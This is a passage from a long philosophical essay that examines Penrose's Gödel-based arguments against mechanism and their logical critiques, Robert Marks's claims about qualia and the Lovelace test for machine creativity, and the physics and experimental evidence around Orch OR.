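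Penrose himself raised the possibility that mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, and he asked how they could then have access to that ideal. The self-correcting program that caused trouble for Lucas partly answers this question. It labels each computation according to whether it runs forever, and every label is eventually right, although no program can list exactly the computations that run forever. So a program can approach a standard that no program can fully meet. This program has nothing like a mathematician's grasp of the idea behind a proof. Penrose thought such a grasp requires a conscious mind, but Gödel's theorem is not evidence for that claim.

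Penrose also argued that his robots could not escape Gödel's theorem by making mistakes. He limited their most confident assertions to a finite number and claimed that it would take a "conspiracy" to make every computational method of removing the errors fail. Some program does remove all the errors from a finite list, since a program can contain a list of those errors and delete them. But to apply Gödel's theorem, someone has to know that a particular program has removed them all, and Penrose's critics can deny that anyone could know this.

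### The argument from "I am F"

Chalmers was the only one of the nine critics to discuss in detail what Penrose considered the central new argument of his book. It doesn't require anyone to examine a system and see that it is sound. "I am F" is shorthand for the claim that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that is in principle available to people. F′ is the system F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. A mathematician who is shown F can reason as follows:

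1. Suppose I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because whatever I can prove is true.
3. F′ is sound too, because it adds to F only the statement "I am F", which is true on this supposition.
4. So the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved the conditional "If I am F, then G(F′) is true."
6. If I am F, then F proves everything I can prove, including this conditional. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
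7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

The same reasoning applies to any formal system other than F. The "I" in the argument stands for an idealised mathematician who has the methods that mathematicians share. Penrose complained that some critics had made the argument sound ridiculous by treating it as a claim about one person's private algorithm.

Chalmers had summarised the argument as starting from "I know that I am F". On that version, it shows only that people cannot know which system they are, as Gödel and Benacerraf had already allowed. Penrose replied that he supposes only "I am F". The mathematician can work out what follows from this without knowing whether it is true, just as a detective can work out what would follow if the butler were guilty. If every step is valid, people are not equivalent to any system that anyone could show them, whatever evidence they might have to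 the contrary.

### Whether anyone can be certain of their own consistency

Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's, and he saw no decisive refutation. He came to believe its weak point is the assumption that we know for certain that we are consistent. Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, largely convinced him of this and suggested the proof, which adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb.

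The proof applies to any reasoner who knows Peano arithmetic, whether a person or a program. B(A) means that the reasoner believes A, and "false" stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. By coding sentences as numbers, as Gödel did, we can construct a sentence G that is true if and only if the reasoner does not believe it. The table gives a slightly shortened version of Chalmers's derivation. Line 1 is a rule, and each of the other lines is a statement the reasoner can assert with complete certainty.

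| Line | Statement | In the reasoner's words | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If I can assert A, I can assert B(A) | When I am certain of something, I am certain that I believe it | Assumption |
| 2 | B(A) and B(A → C) → B(C) | If I believe A, and believe that A implies C, then I believe C | Assumption |
| 3 | B(A) → B(B(A)) | If I believe A, I believe that I believe it | Assumption |
| 4 | Not B(false) | I do not believe a contradiction | Assumption |
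| 5 | G ↔ not B(G) | G is true exactly if I do not believe it | How G is built |
| 6 | B(G) → B(not B(G)) | If I believed G, I would believe that I don't believe it | 1, 2, 5 |
| 7 | B(G) → B(B(G)) | If I believed G, I would also believe that I do believe it | 3 |
| 8 | B(G) → B(false) | So if I believed G, I would believe a contradiction | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| 9 | Not B(G) | So I do not believe G | 4, 8 |
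| 10 | G | So G is true | 5, 9 |
| 11 | B(G) | So I believe G | 1, 10 |

Lines 9 and 11 contradict each other. Nothing in the table implies that the reasoner is a computer or that any formal system captures its methods, so a non-computable mind that accepted these assumptions would contradict itself too. Penrose reached his contradiction by combining "I am F" with assumptions much like these, and he concluded that "I am F" was false. But if the other assumptions already contradict one another, his contradiction gives no reason to reject "I am F".

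Chalmers thought we should give up line 4, although he added that for the purpose of answering Penrose it doesn't matter which line we give up. He concluded that we may well be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty. This means that nobody can be completely certain that everything they could ever be completely certain of is mutually consistent. Accepting this doesn't require anyone to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4, or even that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

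### Penrose's restriction to computations that never halt

Penrose found this conclusion far too drastic. He wrote that the point of a mathematical proof is to produce belief, so mathematicians who use their methods of proof must also trust them. He thought a reasoner could consistently trust itself, provided it could make assertions only about a limited range of things.

To show this, he imagined a reasoner that asserts a P-sentence if and only if the sentence is true. No computer could do this, because it would have to solve the halting problem. The reasoner may privately think about anything, including its own reliability, but it may assert only P-sentences. G is not a P-sentence for this reasoner, because the reasoner's beliefs are not the output of any computation. The reasoner therefore never asserts G, and the contradiction in the table does not arise. Penrose compared this limit to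 the way mathematicians reason about sets, and sets of sets, but not about the set of all sets, which leads to paradox.

This is a good answer to the objection that self-trust is always contradictory. Gödel's theorem still applies under the restriction, because "F is consistent" is equivalent to the P-sentence that a search for a contradiction among F's theorems never halts.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) observed that *Shadows of the Mind* uses "sound" in two senses. Penrose sometimes called a system sound if all the P-sentences it proves are true, and sometimes only if everything it proves is true. He acknowledged this ambiguity and corrected a mistake about ω-consistency that Feferman and two others had found. He maintained that soundness for P-sentences was enough for all his arguments from Gödel's theorem.

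The seven steps above need more than P-sentences. "I am F" is not a P-sentence, because it is about what people can prove. The conditional "If I am F, then G(F′) is true" is not one either, although G(F′) is. If the mathematician may assert only P-sentences, she cannot assert the conditional in step 5, and there is no reason to think that F proves it. Step 3 also fails, because F′ proves a P-sentence S whenever F proves "If I am F, then S", and these conditionals could be false even if every P-sentence that F proves is true. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, the philosopher Johannes Stern found that the same two steps fail even if the restriction is loosened to allow every sentence of arithmetic.

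Penrose could reply that in the full version in his book, the robots never need to assert a conditional, because they keep a separate list of the P-sentences they accept on the hypothesis that they were built in a certain way. But to reach the contradiction, a robot must trust that, given the hypothesis, everything on this list is true.

If the hypothesis is true and the robot trusts the list, it will conclude that the list's Gödel sentence is true and add it to the list. But the Gödel sentence is true only if the list does not yield it, so the list now contains a falsehood and the robot was wrong to trust it. Only a reasoner that is not a machine can safely extend its trust this far. A mechanist will deny that people are entitled to do so, and Penrose cannot insist otherwise without assuming what he set out to prove. The restriction avoids the paradox, but the argument still doesn't refute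 mechanism.

### Truth, provability and paradox

Logicians have since tried to state the argument's assumptions exactly. Reinhardt's and Carlson's results on Lucas's argument used a notion of truth that applies only to sentences that don't mention truth. But in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* (2003), Stewart Shapiro suggested that Penrose's second argument relies on notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability. Such unrestricted notions lead to paradoxes like the liar, so the premises would be inconsistent. Shapiro found that the usual ways of restricting them either make Penrose's reasoning invalid or depend on presuppositions that a mechanist can reject.

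Stern went through the argument line by line and identified two principles behind it. K(A) means that an idealised human mind can prove A.

- If K(A), then A.
- If we have proved A, then K(A).

Step 2 uses the principle that whatever people can prove is true, and step 5 uses the principle that people can prove whatever has just been proved. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these principles cannot both hold for every sentence, although each sounds harmless. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly if people cannot prove D. If people could prove D, it would be true, and so they could not prove it. Therefore they cannot prove D, which makes D true. But this reasoning is itself a proof of D, so people can prove D, which is a contradiction.

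Stern also tried stating the principles with a separate notion of truth, and then limiting the sentences to which they apply. Each time, the assumptions needed to complete the argument were inconsistent. He concluded that the argument is incoherent because it relies on a naive notion of truth or provability. This conclusion depends on his reconstruction of the argument, but he follows Penrose's 1996 wording closely.

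Gödel had expected difficulties of this kind. According to Hao Wang, Gödel believed that resolving such paradoxes would give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) examined this hope using a formal system called DTK, which combines a theory of truth by Feferman with principles about what an idealised mind can prove.

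In DTK, a sentence is determinate if it is capable of being true or false. As Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan, two philosophers in Milan, explain in a note on the system, every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but paradoxical sentences are not. Someone who has proved a sentence may conclude that it is true, or that people can know it, only if the sentence is also provably determinate. Koellner proved that:

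- Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK.
- Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK.
- DTK neither proves nor refutes the claim that the mind surpasses every machine, and the same is true of the claim that some questions are absolutely undecidable.
- These last results still hold if one adds stronger principles about what the mind can prove.

The argument fails in DTK because "I am F" is about every sentence in the system's language, including sentences that are neither true nor false, and so is not itself determinate. The mathematician therefore cannot treat "I am F" as true in step 3, or treat the conditional as known in step 5. The same steps fail when one restricts the principles to arithmetic.

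Koellner's results do not show that mechanism is true, and another theory of truth might give a different result. He gave reasons to doubt that any plausible alternative would help Penrose, but nobody can check every possible theory. *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine* (Stern, 2018) gives an argument against mechanism that works in KF, a well-known theory of truth. Let L be the sentence "L is not true", and suppose that some formal system with ordinary logic proves exactly what people can prove.

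1. The system proves "L or not L", since this is a truth of ordinary logic.
2. So people can prove it too, and whatever they can prove is true.
3. In KF, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its parts is true.
4. So either L or "not L" is true, and each leads to a contradiction.

So if KF is the right theory of truth, no such system exists. But in KF one can prove "L or not L" and also prove that "L or not L" is not true, and Stern was not convinced by an argument that relies on this oddity. The argument also has little to do with computers, because it implies that people cannot prove "L or not L" and so equally rules out a non-computable mind that accepts every truth of ordinary logic.

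### A partial defence of Penrose

Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defended the two steps that Koellner rejected. If "I am F" means only that F matches the human mind in arithmetic, the statement is determinate, and they argued that both steps are then legitimate. The conclusion is weaker than Penrose's: if some system matches the mind in arithmetic, people can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system does not prove. They accepted that the argument remains partly inconclusive because it doesn't exclude a system that captures all the arithmetic people can know.

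Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, stressed that showing that a mind differs from a machine does not show that the mind is superior. They allowed three possibilities for any formal system: people might know an arithmetical truth that the system cannot prove, the system might prove an arithmetical sentence that people cannot know, or people and the system might match in arithmetic but differ elsewhere. The last possibility is compatible with mechanism as a claim about mathematics.

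They added that if a system proves arithmetical statements that people cannot know, people cannot know that the system is consistent. Their proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only truths of arithmetic. A consistent system can have a false axiom, such as the negation of a Gödel sentence. Their reasoning works if "consistent" is replaced with "sound", because people who knew that such a system was sound could come to know everything it proved by running it.

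### Where the arguments stand

Penrose has continued to defend his second argument, including in a 2006 lecture for Gödel's centenary, published in 2011, according to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. But no published version derives his conclusion about mathematics from assumptions that are both consistent and acceptable to a mechanist. Stern thinks that his own results, together with those of Benacerraf, Reinhardt, Per Lindström, Shapiro and Koellner, leave few options for an argument against mechanism based on Gödel's theorems. He suggests that opponents of mechanism look for a different kind of argument, though he notes that nearly all this work assumes classical logic and that logicians could still explore other logics.

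Penrose might not regard this as a serious loss. He wrote in 1996 that the second argument was not his real reason for rejecting computational accounts of the mind. He relied on the simpler idea that people can go beyond any rules they trust. He also knew readers who felt that his longer arguments made the case look weaker. Chalmers had argued in his commentary on the book that anyone unconvinced by the arguments from Gödel has little reason to accept Penrose's claim that physics is non-computable. Penrose answered that he had other motives for his physical proposals.

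The simpler thought doesn't rule out a sound algorithm that people could never recognise as sound. Penrose called such an algorithm far-fetched but conceded that it was not illogical. If the brain is a computer with billions of interacting parts, it would not be surprising if people could not prove that all the mathematics they would ever accept is true.

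## Whether experience and creativity are beyond algorithms

Penrose's arguments are about a skill that few people have. Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, relied instead on experiences that almost everyone has, such as tasting a lemon or being in pain. He also wrote about Gödel and Turing, but his argument from experience doesn't depend on their theorems.

### The taste of a lemon

Marks's examples of algorithms include a recipe for German chocolate cake and the rules of Monopoly, which involve chance. He treated "non-algorithmic" and "non-computable" as synonyms. His argument runs:

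1. Computers run only algorithms.
2. Nobody can write the taste of a lemon, or the pain of having a broken bone set, as an algorithm.
3. So no computer can have these experiences.
4. People do have them.
5. So people have something that no computer can have.

Marks supported the second premise with the example of a man born without taste or smell. You can tell him about the chemicals in a lemon and the mechanics of biting it, but he won't learn what a lemon tastes like. If nobody can explain the experience to him, Marks argued, no programmer can put it into software. He made the same argument in Salvo's *Cannot Compute* in 2023, using an orange.

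The argument is strongest where Marks distinguishes describing an experience from duplicating it. When a doctor set Marks's broken wrist, it hurt a great deal. A program could record everything the doctor did and print "ouch" at the right moment, but that would only describe the pain. For the same reason, a chatbot's excellent paragraph about lemons is no evidence that it has tasted one. The philosopher Frank Jackson made a related point in 1982 about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something that was not among those facts.

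### Two senses of "non-computable"

Marks often introduces his claim with the halting problem. Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* quotes a 2019 talk in which he described the problem and then said that there are also things about human beings that nobody can write code for.

The proof about halting doesn't support that answer. In mathematics, "non-computable" describes functions and problems, which have a correct output for each input, and a taste is neither. One could define a function from what touches a person's tongue to what the person then does and says, but Marks gives no reason to think this function is non-computable, and it is easy to program a robot to wince at acid.

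In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a mathematical argument can show that something is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. In his view, no such argument about the mind is generally accepted, as Turing's proof is.

Marks uses "non-computable" in a looser sense, for anything that running a program cannot bring about. The table shows how the two senses differ.

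| | Can a program work out the answers? | Does running the program produce the thing itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Yes | Yes |
| The halting problem | No | No |
| Digesting a lemon | In principle | No |
| Tasting a lemon | Disputed | Disputed |

No program can digest a lemon, but that doesn't mean stomachs do anything a Turing machine couldn't simulate. Similarly, even if Marks is right that no program can taste a lemon, a computer might still be able to simulate everything the brain does. Searle held both views.

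### Reading a program and running it

The man without taste hears a description, whereas a computer runs its program. This difference matters in Marks's own example of an algorithm, a cake recipe, because you have to follow the recipe to get a cake, not just read it. Experiences don't usually come from explanations, either. A baby tastes a first lemon without anyone describing sourness. If surgeons could repair the man's senses, he would taste lemons too, without first learning any new facts about them.

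The argument also applies to brains. A complete description of the neurons that fire when someone bites a lemon wouldn't give the man the taste, yet people with brains do taste lemons. If the failure of a description showed that no program could have the experience, it would equally show that no brain could. Marks can accept this, because he thinks there is more to the mind than the brain. But his argument is then an objection to every physical account of experience, and it doesn't depend on the fact that computers run algorithms.

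A defender of Marks can answer that a cake also needs flour and cocoa. A computer that follows the recipe using symbols for flour doesn't produce a cake, and perhaps experience needs the right ingredients too. This is a serious possibility, but it is Searle's claim about the causal powers of brains. It needs its own evidence, because we can't infer what tastes are made of from the difficulty of putting them into words.

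Rapaport describes a computer that some would say feels pain. It chats in a friendly way until the user hits a pressure sensor, and then becomes curt. When the user logs in the next day, it complains that he hit it and it hurt. Rapaport thinks one can reasonably infer that the computer was in pain, but leaves readers to decide whether receiving the signal was a felt pain. Most will probably doubt that it was. Marks appeals to the same intuition in a passage quoted by Mind Matters' *AI and “Qualia,” the Ability to Experience*, saying that artificial noses and tongues detect molecules without any pleasure. These intuitions are about very simple devices and may not be reliable for a system as complicated as a brain.

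None of these objections closes what philosophers call the explanatory gap, which is that nobody can say why any process, in a computer or in a brain, should feel like anything. Rapaport suggests that qualia might be computable, might depend on what a system is physically made of, or might be impossible to test for even if they are computable. He admits that they are a "possible exception" to his claim that there is no generally accepted argument that some essential part of cognition is not computable.

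Marks's case therefore amounts to a vivid statement of the explanatory gap and an intuition that programs can't have experience. It gives a good reason not to infer experience from fluent text about experience, but it doesn't show that no program could have it.

### Whether understanding needs qualia

According to a summary of Marks's views in Mind Matters (2020), computers have no qualia, and this "limits actual understanding". That is plausible for words like "sour". But a man who cannot taste can still learn the chemistry of citric acid, choose lemons at a market and know why people put them in tea. He misses something about lemons, but his inability to taste doesn't affect his understanding of long division. Lack of qualia would therefore limit a language model's understanding of some subjects much more than others, unless understanding itself always involves awareness, as Penrose thinks.

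Marks relied on the Chinese room for his argument about understanding in general, but he changed how it works. In his version, Searle searches filing cabinets for a card that matches the question and copies out the answer written on it. Marks called Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a "humongous Chinese room". Marks's room retrieves ready-made answers, so it is closer to Blockhead than to Searle's original, in which the man follows rules. This change makes the lack of understanding more obvious, but GPT-3 does not work by retrieving ready-made answers. In a radio interview published as Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Never Understand What They are Doing*, Marks nevertheless said that a Google chatbot was doing exactly what the man in his room does.

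Some people expect consciousness to emerge as programs become more complex. Marks compared them to a boy who digs through manure because he is sure there is a pony in it. But he also gave good examples of simple parts that together do something none of them could do alone. In one, robot bugs wander over a floor covered in Skittles. A bug picks up a sweet when it bumps into one, and puts it down when it bumps into another. Eventually all the sweets are in piles. Marks attributed the understanding to the programmer, who knows that the piles will form.

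But he pointed out that termites clear wood in a similar way, and that a lung consists of "dumb cells collectively doing smart things". No human programmer oversees either. A brain is also made of cells that understand nothing. That software's parts understand nothing is therefore a poor reason to rule out its becoming conscious, though this doesn't show that it can.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

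In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a computer Charles Babbage had designed but never built, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Marks agrees, and credits the programmer with anything new that a computer produces.

In his 1950 paper, Turing replied that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He also doubted that anyone could be certain their own original work hadn't simply grown out of what they were taught. Marks answered that surprise is not creativity, and he is right, since a roll of the dice can be surprising too. But Turing's reply also shows that someone can write instructions without foreseeing the result. Later in the paper, Turing proposed building a machine that learned like a child, and he expected its teacher to know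 little about what went on inside it.

Computers only do what people program them to do in the sense that every step a program like GPT-3 takes follows from its code, its parameters, its input and any random choices. The same would be true of a creative program, if one were possible. To give the programmers all the credit, Marks needs the stronger claim that they had already thought of what the program would produce, which is false for GPT-3. OpenAI's engineers wrote the training procedure, but they did not choose the parameters it produced. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers had to run experiments to find out how their own model added 36 and 59.

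### The Lovelace test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test based on Lovelace's remark. They thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to trick the judges. Roughly, a system passes their test if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. According to Vice, the system must also be able to repeat the process, and the output must not be something the designers engineered it to produce or the result of a hardware fault.

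Marks applied the test to his own work. With Ben Thompson of Penn State, he had developed simulated swarms for the US Office of Naval Research. In one simulation, "bullies" chased and killed "dweebs", and a program searched for the rules of behaviour that would keep the last dweeb alive longest. It found a solution in which one dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed that dweeb, another took its place.

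No rule called for sacrifice, and the result surprised both researchers. But Marks held that the program failed the test, because it had searched the possible strategies for the best one, as they had told it to. He would have counted it as a pass if the dweebs had started killing bullies, which was not among the possible strategies.

Marks reached the same verdict on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move its programmers had not anticipated. AlphaGo was still doing what they had trained it to do, which was to play Go. Marks said it would have passed if it had beaten everyone at Parcheesi, a game it was never programmed to play.

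### Whether trained models pass

If a system passes when its designers can't explain its output, language models often seem to pass. Nobody wrote their parameters, and Anthropic's researchers could explain only some of what their own model did. Engineers could in principle list every multiplication that led to a poem, but that list would explain the poem about as well as a list of neurons firing would explain how someone wrote a song.

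In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Marks says that even a deep learning system does what people train it to do, and Bringsjord argues that setting up the learning in advance rules out creativity. A later Mind Matters article applies this to GPT-3, arguing that it only carries out its programmers' intention when it learns how words are arranged and generates interesting responses.

This answer shifts the test from whether the designers can explain an output to whether they intended that kind of output. The result then depends on how broadly we describe their intention. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and it could also add numbers and translate sentences, which looks like AlphaGo playing Parcheesi. But if OpenAI intended GPT-3 to produce interesting text of any kind, nothing it could write would fall outside that intention. No output could then pass the test, so we would learn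 nothing about the program by applying it.

The original version has the opposite weakness, because its result depends on what the designers know. If better tools later showed how a model wrote a poem, the poem would no longer count as creative, although neither the poem nor the model had changed. The computer scientist Mark Riedl also complained that the original test lacks clear, measurable criteria. R&D World describes his alternative, Lovelace 2.0, in which a person asks for a type of work that meets certain requirements, and a referee checks that the request isn't impossible. Chatbots now meet many requests of this kind. Marks could grant that and still call the result imitation, because Riedl's test measures what a program can make, not where the ideas came from.

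### Flashes of genius

Marks also cites what creative people have said about their best ideas as evidence that human creativity is non-algorithmic. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, the chemist Friedrich Kekulé and the inventor Nikola Tesla all compared the moment of discovery to a flash of lightning. Paul McCartney woke up with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and spent about a month asking people whether they had heard it before.

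These stories show that ideas can arrive without their creators noticing how they formed. An unconscious computation would feel the same to them. McCartney, for example, could not tell by introspection whether the tune was new or came from his memory, so he feared he had copied it.

Marks cites the philosopher Jay Richards's argument that if people only ever connected old ideas, they would soon run out of new ones. But the number of combinations grows very fast. The 12 notes of the scale make about 430 million different eight-note melodies, even without varying the rhythm, and each new idea can be combined with others in turn.

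In a conversation with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Marks argued more briefly that once someone reduces a concept to a formula a computer can use, it is by definition no longer creative. Computers are therefore uncreative by definition, but this doesn't show that people are creative in that sense, and neither do the flashes of genius.

### Marks's case since GPT-3

In 2022, Marks gave several examples of GPT-3's failures, including a test in which the economist Gary Smith asked it six times who the president of the United States was and never got the right answer. Marks advised anyone who wanted to use AI for writing to stick to narrow subjects such as weather reports and sports results, and not to expect creativity or a coherent story. That advice is out of date because current models can keep a story coherent over many pages.

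His main argument did not depend on those failures. He had accepted that common sense might be algorithmic. One test of common sense uses sentences such as "I can't cut that tree down with that axe. It is too small", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Programs were already scoring above 90 per cent on some sets of these sentences, although he doubted that the scores meant much. He held that even a program with perfect scores would not understand its answers.

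In January 2026 Marks called large language models "incredible" and expected them to change how people do everything, but he had not changed his case against AI understanding or creativity. These views are consistent, because better writing doesn't show that a program has experiences.

It is harder to reconcile with his remark in 2019 that creativity is the "most testable" of the things people do that computers can't. If programmers are taken to have intended whatever their model learns to do, no future achievement could be evidence against his claim. Georgios Mappouras, an AI researcher whom Marks has interviewed about the limitations of the Lovelace test, doesn't rule out creative machines and wants to develop a test that could recognise one.

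## What a non-computable mind would consist of

If some power of the human mind is beyond computation, something in a person must supply it. Penrose expects to find it in the physics of the brain. Gödel, Marks and the philosopher Angus Menuge look outside physics, to a mind or soul not made of matter. Much of their disagreement is about whether a computer could in principle simulate everything that matter does.

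### Whether physics is computable

A program can calculate a planet's orbit by computing its position in small time steps, and smaller steps give a more accurate result. The other known laws of physics seem to allow the same approach. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the thesis that a Turing machine, perhaps with a source of random numbers, can simulate physics to any desired precision. He saw no compelling reason to believe that any physical process solves non-computable problems.

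Current quantum theory doesn't help Penrose. A particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possibilities, such as being here and being there. Between measurements the superposition changes smoothly, according to an equation that a program can solve as accurately as anyone needs. When someone measures the particle, the superposition collapses to one possibility at random, with probabilities that a program can also calculate. A program can make random choices too, and such choices would not explain how mathematicians recognise truths.

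Penrose therefore needs new physics. He looks for it in the collapse of the quantum state, where he already thinks quantum theory is incomplete, for a reason unrelated to minds. According to Aaronson, Penrose agrees that the current theory, taken literally, implies that every possibility happens in some branch of reality, but finds this so absurd that he concludes the theory needs changing.

Penrose's argument from Gödel sets a very high standard for the new theory. Suppose the brain contained an "oracle", a component that solved the halting problem for every Turing machine. Penrose wrote in 1996 that his reasoning would show that people surpass even this device. It would also apply to a stronger oracle that solved the halting problem for machines equipped with the first one, and so on indefinitely. If the reasoning rules out anything that someone can specify exactly, it may also rule out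 any exact theory physicists eventually find.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose's proposal for the collapse is objective reduction, in which superpositions collapse by themselves, whether or not anyone measures them. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested where in the brain this might matter. Their joint theory is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR:

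1. Neurons contain microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, which can take more than one shape.
2. Tubulin molecules in many neurons enter a shared superposition of shapes, so each atomic nucleus is in two very slightly different places.
3. Mass curves spacetime, so the two arrangements of mass correspond to two differently curved spacetimes. Penrose holds that such a combination is unstable.
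4. It collapses after a time of about t = ħ/E_G. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements.
5. One arrangement of shapes remains. It affects the connections between neurons, and so what the person does.
6. Each such collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

The theory is called "orchestrated" because the microtubules are supposed to organise the superpositions so that their collapses are useful. Gravity is weak, so E_G is tiny for one molecule, and a collapse within a useful time needs a great many molecules. The table takes one figure from *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński) and two from the critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026).

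| Tubulins in one superposition | Time to collapse |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.025 seconds |
| About 10¹⁵ | 0.0000001 seconds |

Hameroff and Penrose first chose the middle figure, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. Since 2014 they have also used the shortest time, which matches vibrations that one research group has reported in microtubules. At that timescale, a superposition has to survive only very briefly, but it must include about one ten-thousandth of the brain's tubulin.

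Anyone can calculate t from the formula, so the non-computability has to come in elsewhere. Penrose explained in 1996 that he meant the choice in step 5, which determines the arrangement that results. The timing need not be non-computable. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a very similar account of collapse in which the choice is purely random, and Penrose called his own reasons for expecting a non-computable choice "admittedly far from conclusive". So the formula and the role of microtubules could both be right even if everything the brain does is computable.

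### Tegmark's calculation and the reply

Contact with the surroundings easily destroys a superposition. If a nearby ion moves differently depending on where a particle is, the ion's motion records the particle's position, and the two possibilities stop behaving as parts of one quantum state. Physicists call this decoherence, and if it happens before gravity can act, Penrose's process never starts.

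Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long a quantum superposition would last in the brain. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions both inside and outside the cell. Collisions would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a pulse of electric charge in two places at once along the tube, and found that the nearest ion alone would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Both times are far shorter than those of thought and speech, which take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

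Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about neurons but objected that nobody had proposed a superposed pulse in microtubules. In Orch OR, atomic nuclei shift by about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less than the separation Tegmark assumed. Under his formula, a superposition lasts longer when the separation is smaller. After this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They added that a gel of the protein actin might keep the water around microtubules orderly and protect the superposition for longer. *Quantum Models of Mind* later repeated the calculation in two ways and got very different answers.

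| Estimate for microtubules | Seconds before decoherence |
|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues, corrected formula | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues, with actin gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind*, interaction with ions | 10⁻⁹ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind*, interaction with dipoles | 10⁻¹⁶ |

For 40 collapses a second, each superposition must last 0.025 seconds. Only the estimate with the gel is long enough, and the corrected formula gives a time that is too short by a factor of at least 250. Hagan and colleagues also argued that their corrections invalidate one of the formula's assumptions, and that the formula wrongly predicts longer-lasting superpositions in warmer surroundings. If so, their own figure is as doubtful as Tegmark's. Tegmark had attacked a version of the theory that Penrose and Hameroff do not hold, but they have yet to show that their own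 version would work in a warm brain. Penrose called it "an extraordinary challenge" to see how a superposition could extend across many separate neurons.

### What the recent experiments measured

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay it. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave such a drug to eight male rats. They then timed how long each rat breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane before it stopped turning itself over when placed on its back. After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average.

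All the sessions with the drug came after those without it, so the rats may simply have become used to isoflurane. Even four rats that had not received the drug took 69 seconds longer by the end of a series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain only about 40 seconds of the delay in the main group. A second group on the same schedule with dummy injections throughout would have been a better check. Ma and Wang report that a study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other drugs.

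Even if isoflurane acts on microtubules, it may do so by ordinary chemistry. It also has other targets. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* attributes its effect mainly to GABA-A receptors, which reduce neuronal activity, and *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* identifies another receptor it acts on.

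The tubulin in microtubules contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures*, calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophan units in microtubules could emit light cooperatively, a quantum effect called superradiance. Their experiments confirmed a predicted increase in the share of absorbed light that is re-emitted.

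*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which absorbed energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, or 5.8 nanometres with isoflurane present. Both distances are shorter than a single tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres. These results make quantum effects in microtubules more credible, but they concern light and energy, whereas Orch OR needs a superposition of mass that spans many neurons and lasts until gravity ends it.

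An experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy tested the physics of collapse without any brain tissue. If collapses are random, they should jostle charged particles slightly, making them give off faint radiation. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, including Diósi, calculated how much radiation there should be and looked for it. Their measurements ruled out the simplest version of the Diósi–Penrose model, which has no adjustable parameters.

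Versions that spread each particle's mass over a larger region predict less radiation, so they can still be consistent with the 2021 result. But spreading out the mass also lowers E_G, so Orch OR would need even more tubulin to collapse in the same time. One could instead keep Penrose's formula and deny that collapse jostles particles at random. Physicists have since looked for the radiation with other detectors, and *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) reexamines what the 2021 result excluded.

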